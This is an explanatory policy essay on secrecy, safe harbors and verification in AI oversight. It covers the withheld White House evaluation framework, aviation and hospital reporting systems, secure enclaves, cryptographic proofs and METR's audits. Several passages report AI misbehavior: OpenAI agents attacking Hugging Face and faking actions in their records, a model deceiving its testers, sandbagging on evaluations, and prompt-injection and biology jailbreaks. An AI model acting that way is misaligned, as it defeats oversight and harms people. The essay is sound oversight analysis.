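The White House won't publicly release its framework for testing frontier AI models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. A White House official had told Axios the day before that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

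*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that by early September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had asked the White House to release the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had requested it under FOIA on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the White House science office soon produced 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining the government's vulnerability clearinghouse, the identities of the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programs.

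On October 30, twelve weeks after the request, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld documents that came with the refusal:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a secrecy law, and privileged or internal government discussions |
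| A May draft of an executive order, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged or internal government discussions |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, a secrecy law, and confidential commercial information |

The secrecy law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The government listed no terms for joining the clearinghouse. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by November 6.

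The government has serious reasons for some of this secrecy. It says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". If the classified benchmark became public, developers could train their models to pass it, and foreign governments would learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Foreign spies would learn from a list of trusted partners which companies have early access to a powerful hacking model, and so which to break into. The government also says it compiled that list from customer lists that AI companies gave it in confidence. If it published them, the companies might share less next time. Officials also need candid legal advice, which they may not get if every draft becomes public.

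These reasons are much weaker for the framework's text. Protect Democracy says it wants to know how a company takes part and how officials decide who gets access, and is not asking for the benchmark or the threshold that makes a model "covered". Officials had already discussed that procedure with a roomful of companies, and the White House official's remark in August implied that it was unclassified. Parts of the text may still be sensitive, such as how agencies guard the models they receive, but it would be surprising if all seven pages were.

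Officials may have classified the framework after August. The rules allow them to classify a document even after someone has requested it, as long as a senior official approves. A judge may also want to know how 28 messages to AI companies became classified, since the government normally sends classified information only to people with clearances.

The argument about cooperation doesn't justify hiding the framework either. Companies need to know that an agency will protect their secrets, and published rules would reassure them more than secret ones, especially if they haven't joined yet. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether companies are taking part because the government keeps their information private or because they saw it take Anthropic's models off the market in June.

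### Ways to tell the public more

An agency can publish a summary and withhold the dangerous details. For the biology jailbreak, CAISI could announce that it tested a developer's safeguards, found a serious weakness and confirmed that the fix worked, without describing the method. The Department of Agriculture did something similar when it named the stores but withheld their sales figures. The public would still have to trust whoever wrote the summary. It would help if the agency stated what kinds of information it had left out, as California requires companies to do when they redact their published safety documents.

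Delayed release suits information that becomes less dangerous with time. The five years of confidentiality available under a cooperative research agreement are far too long for most AI test results. ChatGPT didn't exist five years before December 2026. Protect Democracy argues that information about the government's reviews can go stale within weeks because new models appear so often. An agency could instead tie publication to an event, such as the developer fixing the flaw or withdrawing the model. It would first need to check that a jailbreak didn't also work on other companies' models, and some biology methods may never be safe to publish.

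The government could also publish its criteria without publishing individual decisions. It could explain how it chooses trusted partners, what recourse a rejected company has and what officials may do with a model they are testing, while keeping the benchmark and the list of partners secret. This would do little harm to security and would address much of the complaint about the framework, but it would not reveal whether officials follow their own criteria.

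Legislators could check that. FOIA doesn't authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress, and committees regularly read classified documents in secure rooms. Members of the relevant committees could compare the framework with the list of partners and ask why one company was included and another wasn't. They would need staff who understand AI, and they couldn't tell voters much of what they had read. But Congress has a practical reason to look, because it repeatedly has to decide whether to renew the 2015 cybersecurity law. A senior official said the vulnerability clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law, according to Protect Democracy.

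A judge in a FOIA case can also read the disputed records in private before deciding whether the government may withhold them. The framework is only seven pages long, so reading it would take little time.

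## Protection against penalties for those who share

A regulator can keep a company's report secret and still fine the company for what it contains. A company that has made a serious mistake may therefore care more about use limits than about secrecy. Lawmakers have tried four main designs, often in combination:

| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for reporters | A penalty for a violation that the reporter has disclosed | Careless people may report just to escape punishment |
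| A receiving body with no enforcement power | The reader of a report acting as its author's prosecutor | The body can't order anyone to fix the problem |
| Removal of names | Anyone tracing a report to its author | The details may give the author away |
| A bar on use in court | Lawsuits that rely on the report | Injured people lose evidence |

Suppose a company would lose $40 million if an incident were exposed and $10 million if it disclosed the incident itself. Staying silent then has the lower expected cost when the chance of exposure is below 25%. If $6 million of the $10 million is fines and a safe harbor removes them, that threshold falls to 10%. A regulator cannot waive the remaining $4 million, which comes from lost customers and bad press. Removing names could reduce that loss, but so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one had written a report.

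### What aviation learned

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for more detail. They then remove the names, send the reporter a dated receipt, and pass warnings to the FAA and the industry.

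The reporter gets two kinds of protection. First, FAA rules forbid the agency from using a report in an enforcement case unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can record the violation but waives the fine or suspension. The waiver applies only if the reporter sent the report within ten days and committed no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been unintentional, and must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the person was unfit to fly.

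NASA has received more than two million reports, with around 100,000 arriving in a typical recent year. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. These figures are good evidence that people will report their own mistakes to a body they trust. They are weaker evidence of how common any particular mistake is, because people choose whether to report.

Many airlines run a second kind of program, under an agreement with the FAA and usually a union. A committee with one member from each party reviews employees' reports and must agree on how to respond. It usually recommends retraining or a change of procedure instead of punishment. The programs exclude crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety. Because the airline is on the committee, employees also need protection from their employer. American Airlines' program for pilots lapsed in 2008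 amid a dispute over discipline.

It is harder to show that this reporting made flying safer. A joint government and industry safety team reported that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The airline programs spread during those years, but so did better equipment for warning pilots about terrain and other aircraft.

Reports also help prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come within a nautical mile of each other there, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation, 15,214 times since October 2021. The danger had been evident in voluntary reports and FAA data for years.

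### Hospitals and the courts

Hospitals worry more about lawsuits than about losing a license. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a patient safety organization, a private body that compares cases from many hospitals and suggests improvements. Regulators can't run these organizations. The analysis is privileged, so patients' lawyers generally can't demand it or use it in court. The law makes narrow exceptions, including one for evidence of a crime.

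The privilege doesn't cover a patient's medical records or other original documents. An injured patient can still use these to prove what happened, but can't use the hospital's own explanation of why it happened. This lets the hospital be candid, but somewhat weakens the patient's case.

Courts have disagreed about which documents the law protects. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court stopped a state regulator from obtaining Walgreens' internal reports on errors by three pharmacists. Florida voters had given patients a constitutional right to see records of medical mistakes, and state law required hospitals to keep certain incident reports. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that hospitals couldn't make those reports privileged by also sending them to a patient safety organization. In 2024 a federal appeals court interpreted the privilege more broadly, holding that a document can remain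 privileged even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose.

A hospital's lawyers have to predict all this before anyone writes the report, so an uncertain privilege probably discourages some of the candor it is meant to protect. Even so, in 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that 80% of those hospitals thought the organization's feedback had helped prevent further harm. That is encouraging, but it is the hospitals' opinion and doesn't show how many patients avoided injury.

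### The cybersecurity law of 2015

Industry information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) date from the late 1990s, and each traditionally serves one sector, such as finance or water. An ISAC can't fine its members, but a company that shares information through one might still worry about privacy lawsuits or antitrust law. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly to remove those worries.

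The Act protects "cyber threat indicators", such as technical signs of an attack, and "defensive measures" against one. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange either for cybersecurity purposes. Another section of the Code excludes price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans from that exemption. The Act also requires courts to dismiss lawsuits against private companies for sharing or receiving the information in the way the Act requires.

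This immunity covers only the act of sharing. If a company's poor security exposes its customers' data, the customers can't sue the company for telling others how the attacker got in, but they can still sue over the breach.

The Act also limits how governments can use the information they receive. Federal agencies may use it only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, preventing specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting certain crimes such as fraud and espionage. No level of government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, although the information can inform new cybersecurity rules. Because this restriction covers only lawful activities, a company that has broken the law can't be sure of its protection.

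*CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that a company sharing information with the government is immune from lawsuits only if it shares through the Department of Homeland Security's process. The immunity doesn't expressly cover sharing with other agencies, such as the FBI.

Under the Act, agencies can't make a contract depend on whether a company provides indicators. They also can't withhold indicators from a company because it provides none. These rules keep sharing voluntary, but they prevent the government from cutting off free riders.

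### Why companies left the sharing system

The Act's main channel is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system through which computers at companies and agencies exchange signs of attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, runs it. The department's inspector general counted participants and shared items in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

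| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The Act was in force throughout these years, yet participation fell by almost two thirds. Legal protection wasn't enough to keep companies in the system. In an earlier review, quoted by The Record, the inspector general blamed the fall in participation partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supply data. The inspector general attributed much of the drop in volume to one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. DHS OIG (2022) had also found limited progress in improving the quality of the information.

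The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. If it left, most of the volume would disappear. The system costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

Only 10 of the 135 participants the inspector general approached responded. They found the system useful, but dissatisfied participants may not have replied. Companies that left may have kept sharing through ISACs or private groups, so the figures don't show that sharing as a whole collapsed.

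They also do not show that the Act achieved nothing. *Implementation of CISA 2015*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, says the Act led to automated sharing tools that companies previously lacked. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) notes that Homeland Security was already building its system under other powers. The legal protections may have mattered most to companies deciding whether to connect to that system.

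### A law that keeps nearly expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025. On November 12 Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. The Act then lapsed again until February 3, when the next funding law renewed it until September 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

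DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that another stopgap funding bill moved the deadline to December 11, 2026. The protections were therefore still in force in early December, with less than a week left. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

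A long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support in both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. He wants to add a provision that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

The lapse was an accidental test of how much companies rely on the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing despite the lack of a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. This is one person's impression, but it fits the participation figures. Companies with established partners can continue under private contracts, while a newcomer's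 lawyers have to work out what happens to information shared the day before the law expires. AI companies that are still deciding how to share are mostly in the same position as these newcomers.

### Which AI findings the law covers

The Act doesn't specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. It protects sharing for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from threats and vulnerabilities. Many AI safety findings concern harm to people instead. The following is a rough reading of how the law would apply, which no court has confirmed:

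| Finding | Does the Act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|
| Hackers tried to steal a model's weights | Yes |
| A model found a flaw in widely used software | Yes |
| A hidden instruction on a web page can take over an AI agent | Probably |
| A rival used fake accounts to copy a model | Arguable |
| A jailbreak gets a model to help with biological weapons | Doubtful |
| A model deceived the people testing it | Probably not |
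| A training method made a model more willing to break rules | Probably not |

Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he wants Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks. Such terms would help with copied models but not with the last two findings in the table, because neither involved an attack by an outsider.

If the developer with the biology jailbreak wants to tell a rival about it, the developer's lawyer could argue that a biology filter is a security control on a computer system, so a way around it is a vulnerability. A more cautious lawyer would reply that the filter protects the public rather than the computer. The developer could still share the jailbreak under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which contractually limits how other members use the information. But a contract between companies can't stop a third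 party from suing or a regulator from opening a case.

Telling CAISSI would be safer in one respect, because the testing center isn't a regulator and can't fine anyone. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, so a developer that sent it the jailbreak wouldn't be using Homeland Security's process. The developer would need a written promise that CAISSI won't pass the report to an agency that can punish the developer, and even that might not bind the other agency. The FTC has already subpoenaed AI companies' safety records, and volunteering a safety report to someone else wouldn't make it immune.

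California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it has no equivalent of the 2015 Act's bar on using shared information to regulate. A company that reports an incident on time can therefore give the attorney general the first evidence that it broke its own safety framework.

### The planned AI-ISAC

In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC to serve a technology instead of a sector. The plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House's cyber office.

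Progress on an AI information-sharing center has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described a "pre-decisional memo" that was still moving through government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He had no launch date and said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do for themselves. In July Gekker and colleagues were still recommending the creation of such a center.

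By then, the White House had launched a different body, the clearinghouse for software flaws under Executive Order 14409. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the clearinghouse includes developers of open-source models, though officials didn't say which ones. It is not designed for reports of AI models misbehaving.

CISA's position has also become uncertain. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was conspicuously missing from public discussion of the administration's new AI task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. Daniel also said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts to its funding and staff. CISA may therefore find it hard to recruit members for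 a new center, and a lack of recruitment contributed to the problems with Automated Indicator Sharing.

### Rules for an AI sharing body

Gekker and colleagues want a sharing body to handle disclosures predictably and apply its rules consistently, so that members don't fear disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive harm. NASA's record supports this. Pilots can read the conditions for a waiver before they report, and they have seen NASA keep its promise for half a century. A new AI body would have no such record, so it would need to publish its rules and perhaps let outsiders check whether it follows them.

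The agenda also calls for a clear scope that includes incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and ways AI systems fail, and excludes product plans and commercial coordination. The hospital cases show how much trouble a vague boundary can cause. An AI body could avoid some of that trouble by keeping two separate documents: a factual incident report for any regulator entitled to one, and a protected analysis of the causes to share with other developers.

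Recipients would be allowed to use shared information only to reduce risks, and different members might see different amounts of it. Gekker and colleagues suggest that legal protection for people who report in good faith "could help encourage participation". They seem right to be cautious, since many companies left a system that already offered such protection. They also want the body to send members early warnings they can act on, even if incomplete, and to guard its own computers closely, because a store of every developer's weaknesses would attract spies.

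Finally, the agenda recommends stable funding and measures against free riding, such as fees or a duty to contribute in return for access. A private AI-ISAC could impose these on its members. A federal system under the 2015 Act couldn't refuse indicators to a company for failing to supply its own. This is a good reason for industry to run the exchange with the government as a member, though the exchange would then need a way to stop its largest funders from writing rules that favor themselves.

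These rules come from expert judgment and have not been tested together. Aviation is also an imperfect model for them. NASA's system mostly protects individuals who admit to small mistakes, while the airline remains responsible for safety. An AI-ISAC would protect companies, whose mistakes may affect millions of people. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI-ISAC would depend on each one even more than Automated Indicator Sharing depends on its largest contributor.

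### Does protection shelter negligence?

A careless company could abuse a safe harbor by reporting its violations to avoid penalties without changing its behavior, as has happened in aviation. Besides its programs for individuals, the FAA lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations. The violation must be inadvertent, and the airline must report it promptly, before the FAA finds out, stop it at once and fix the cause.

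In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It had made almost 60,000 flights with them. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure but let the planes keep flying, and they made another 1,451 flights before Southwest completed the inspections. Six of the planes had cracks. The case became public because FAA inspectors complained to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

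The rules required Southwest to stop the violation immediately, so the fault lay largely with the official who was supposed to enforce them. But a safe harbor also gives companies and officials a friendly way to close a case, and a regulator that relies on companies to report their own violations may hesitate to punish them. AI regulators would rely heavily on such reports because they can observe so little themselves.

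Defenders of safe harbors usually reply that the protection excludes crimes and deliberate violations. This exclusion works reasonably well for a pilot who misheard an instruction. It is harder to apply to a company, where one team may know about a risk that the executives who approved a release did not. Much of what the public would call negligence also falls between an honest mistake and a deliberate violation, as when a company releases a model with monitoring it knows is weak. A law for AI companies would need to explicitly exclude reckless conduct, and probably limit how often a company can claim protection for the same kind of failure.

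Another reply is that mandatory reporting can continue alongside voluntary reporting. The 2015 Act does not change other reporting duties, and a 2022 law described by the Congressional Research Service requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. A similar system for AI would protect voluntary reports of near misses and require companies to report serious harm without immunity. The weakness is that a company gains by calling a serious incident a near miss, so the regulator has to define the two categories and be able to inspect the original records.

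The most defensible safe harbor would protect a company's report and analysis but let regulators and victims use the underlying facts if they find them independently. It would also set a deadline for reporting. If the ten-day limit for pilots had applied to OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, the company would have reported too late to be protected.

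## Checking a company's claims while its secrets stay protected

A safe harbor may persuade a company to submit a report, but the recipient still sees only what the company chose to include. A full inspection would solve that problem, but it would also show outsiders the model weights, training methods and customer records that the company most wants to protect. Companies and evaluators have therefore looked for ways to check a claim while revealing as little confidential information as possible.

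A company can mislead without stating anything false. Suppose a developer's biology safeguards fail against 10% of attacks, and the developer tests them with 20 attacks at a time. On average, two attacks in each test will succeed, but in about one test in eight, none will. If the developer runs the test ten times, it has a 73% chance of getting at least one result in which every attack fails. It can then report only that test and truthfully say that all 20 attacks failed. Anyone who saw all ten tests would count about 20 successful attacks out of 200, which is close to the true rate of 10%.

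This is selective disclosure, which means reporting true results and leaving out others that would change their meaning. A larger test makes selective disclosure harder. If the developer has to use 200 attacks at once, the chance of a perfect result falls below one in a billion. Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, in which evaluators write down the questions, the measure and the standard for success before anyone knows the results. A developer could still rehearse in private before registering a test, so pre-registration works best when an outsider writes the attacks and the developer has never seen them.

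### Testing a model without holding a copy

A company reveals the least when it lets an outsider check its model by sending questions through an interface, much as a customer does. The outsider can expose a false claim that the model refuses certain requests, but gets weaker evidence of what the model can do, because it may refuse tasks it is able to perform.

The company also runs the computers, so it could record the evaluator's questions and train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent. They suggest that evaluators add canary data, distinctive text that would later reveal whether the company had trained a model on the test.

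An evaluator who tests a model through an interface also can't be sure that customers get the same model. Comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers can help. But if the company loosens a filter or connects the same model to a new tool a week later, the test result may no longer apply.

Structured access can go much deeper. An evaluator may get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without refusing, to find out what an attacker could do if every safeguard failed. The company may also reveal the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or let the evaluator examine the model's internal activity or train the model further. These kinds of access help evaluators detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The American and British testing institutes have had some of this access under their agreements with companies.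 Deeper access is riskier for the company, partly because detailed probabilities make a model easier to copy by distillation.

### Documents, and who may read which parts

Evaluators have to read internal documents and talk to staff to learn who overruled a warning before a model's release, or which incidents the company didn't disclose, because testing the model won't reveal either. A company can have evaluators work at its offices, on monitored computers and under a nondisclosure agreement, so that no copies leave the building.

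Brundage and colleagues point to "clean teams" in corporate mergers as a model. When one company considers buying a competitor, a small group can read the competitor's secrets as long as its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could also divide the work so that no single auditor sees every secret.

Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Under the same proposal, a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive an auditor's full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends tiered disclosure, for estimates of catastrophic risk.

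Under a tiered system, readers of the public version can't judge what it leaves out. A blacked-out paragraph could contain instructions for a jailbreak or an admission that a safeguard doesn't work. The public version is therefore much more useful if someone independent has also read the full version and can say whether the omissions matter.

### Secure enclaves

Sometimes neither side can show its secrets to the other. Suppose the developer with the biology jailbreak has built a fix and wants an evaluator to confirm that it works. The evaluator has 500 attacks of its own. It doesn't want to show them to the developer, which could train the model to block those attacks and no others, and the developer won't hand over its weights. A secure enclave, isolated hardware that runs agreed code on secret inputs, lets them run the test anyway:

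1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, try each attack, grade the answers and output one number. Both read the code and calculate its fingerprint, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the program.
2. The hardware starts the program in protected memory that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. It then issues a certificate containing the fingerprint of the running program, signed with a key that only genuine hardware should hold.
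3. Both sides check the certificate. The developer then sends its weights and the evaluator sends its attacks, encrypted so that only this program can open them.
4. The program runs the test.
5. Only the agreed number leaves the enclave, for example that 9 of the 500 attacks succeeded. The program then deletes the weights and the attacks.

A score out of 500 carries about nine bits of information, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of billions of bytes or more. The evaluator therefore learns almost nothing about the weights. That protection weakens if the evaluator can keep asking for new outputs, so the two sides also need to agree on the number of outputs.

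Both sides still have to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to steal the keys behind such certificates. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a developer would have if the enclave were in its own data center, so a host that both sides trust would be safer.

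The enclave also can't prove that the developer supplied the same model its customers use. The evaluator has to check that separately, perhaps by comparing the two models' answers. If the grading program labels a dangerous answer as harmless, the score will be wrong even if the enclave works correctly.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying data without seeing it, has tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. According to Brundage and colleagues, the three organizations used OpenMined's PySyft software and enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips to protect both sides' secrets. As of January 2026, their tests had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

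That is encouraging evidence that the steps work, but they would be harder to carry out on a frontier model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips to hold it, and the connections between the chips would need protection too.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model, and it doesn't require trusted hardware:

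1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the weights but that the developer can't later match to a different model.
2. The evaluator sends a question, along with a random number that settles the chance choices the model makes while writing its answer.
3. The developer runs the model on its own computers. Besides the answer, it produces a proof that every step of the calculation followed correctly from the committed weights, the question and the random number.
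4. The evaluator checks the proof against the commitment, without ever seeing the weights. Only the commitment, the answer and the proof leave the company.

The evaluator has to supply the random number. Otherwise, the developer could repeat the trick with the ten safety tests by running the model with different random numbers until it gave a safe answer, then proving that this answer was genuine.

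In this basic version, the developer sees the questions, so the evaluator can't safely reuse them. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is harmless, or that the developer gives its customers the committed model. And the proof is reliable only if nobody has broken the cryptography it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the algorithms in which they found weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell whether any proof system is affected.

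Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and the proof was under 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to 500 questions would take about five days. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a single run of a trillion-weight model would take about 19 hours. Researchers may have found faster methods since, but proofs are still more practical for spot checks on small models than for a full safety test of a frontier model.

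### How METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports

Enclaves and proofs can confirm a calculation, but they can't be used to judge whether a company has good reasons for thinking its model is safe. Somebody has to read the company's whole argument for that, including the parts the public can't see.

METR, the independent evaluator, has done this several times for Anthropic. In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. Brundage and colleagues note that METR could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable because it had seen the hidden passages.

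METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later Claude Opus 4.6, and the reviewers again worked from an unredacted copy. They judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. They published reviews of two versions of the report, one from February and one from March, and promised an update if changes to Anthropic's public version affected their opinions. Without such a promise, a company could win approval for one document and publish another.

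When METR reviewed another Anthropic report for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's own internal review. They also got answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced their conclusions, so that readers would know when they had to take METR's word.

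This is a real check on redactions but a weaker one on omissions, because Anthropic wrote the report. METR has also reviewed single sections of Anthropic's longer risk reports, most recently one on misalignment in October, but its approval of a section would fall far short of approving the company as a whole.

### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

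| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits, after an original plan for two days |
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI added about whether the test itself contributed to the behavior |
| Outside the scope | OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies |
| Evidence | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, a copy of their message board, and conversations with nine researchers |
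| Payment | None, though OpenAI provided free use of its models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | METR could describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the start of the public report that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is a form of tiered disclosure in which an outsider who has seen the fuller version vouches for the public one.

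The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them complete records. For the first two visits they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other evaluators could use the same technique whenever a company holds two sets of records that should match.

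The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. They also couldn't read all the records in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR did not catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any lies. The records may not be entirely reliable either, since about 7% of them include actions that agents had faked.

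METR had proposed broader access before the investigation began. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyze their training data. That data might explain why the agents behaved as they did, which the August investigation did not cover.

The terms were weaker still in a pilot earlier in 2026 in which METR assessed four companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR disclosing its departure. If a fifth company had joined and left after seeing an unflattering draft, readers would not have known. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It still preferred these terms to earlier ones, under which it had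 to submit certain reports to companies for approval.

### Audits with different levels of assurance

An evaluator who spends three weeks with one model and one who spends a year inside the company may both report finding no serious problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that would help readers tell such findings apart. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

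| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | One system through an interface, and a few internal documents | Differences between policy and practice, hidden models, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Several systems in more depth, unredacted safety arguments, computing records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the areas they sampled, sophisticated fraud |
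| 3. High | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | The internals of every model, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | All of this plus the hardware, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the higher levels, auditors examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the danger. Auditors might correctly find that a public chatbot is well protected but miss a more capable model with fewer restrictions that runs inside the company. They might also check the chatbot's security but not the research computers from which a thief could steal the weights.

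In higher-level audits, auditors also look for what a company hasn't disclosed. In compute accounting, they compare the computing power a company has with the uses it reports. If the records account for 97% of that computing power, any hidden training can have used only the other 3%. That may still be enough for a dangerous model, so the auditors need to know how much computing power such a model would take. They can also sample logs at random and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

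If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. In the theory of voluntary disclosure, customers similarly push companies to disclose by assuming the worst about those that stay silent. Auditors can judge a refusal better than customers can because they know exactly what the company refused to show.

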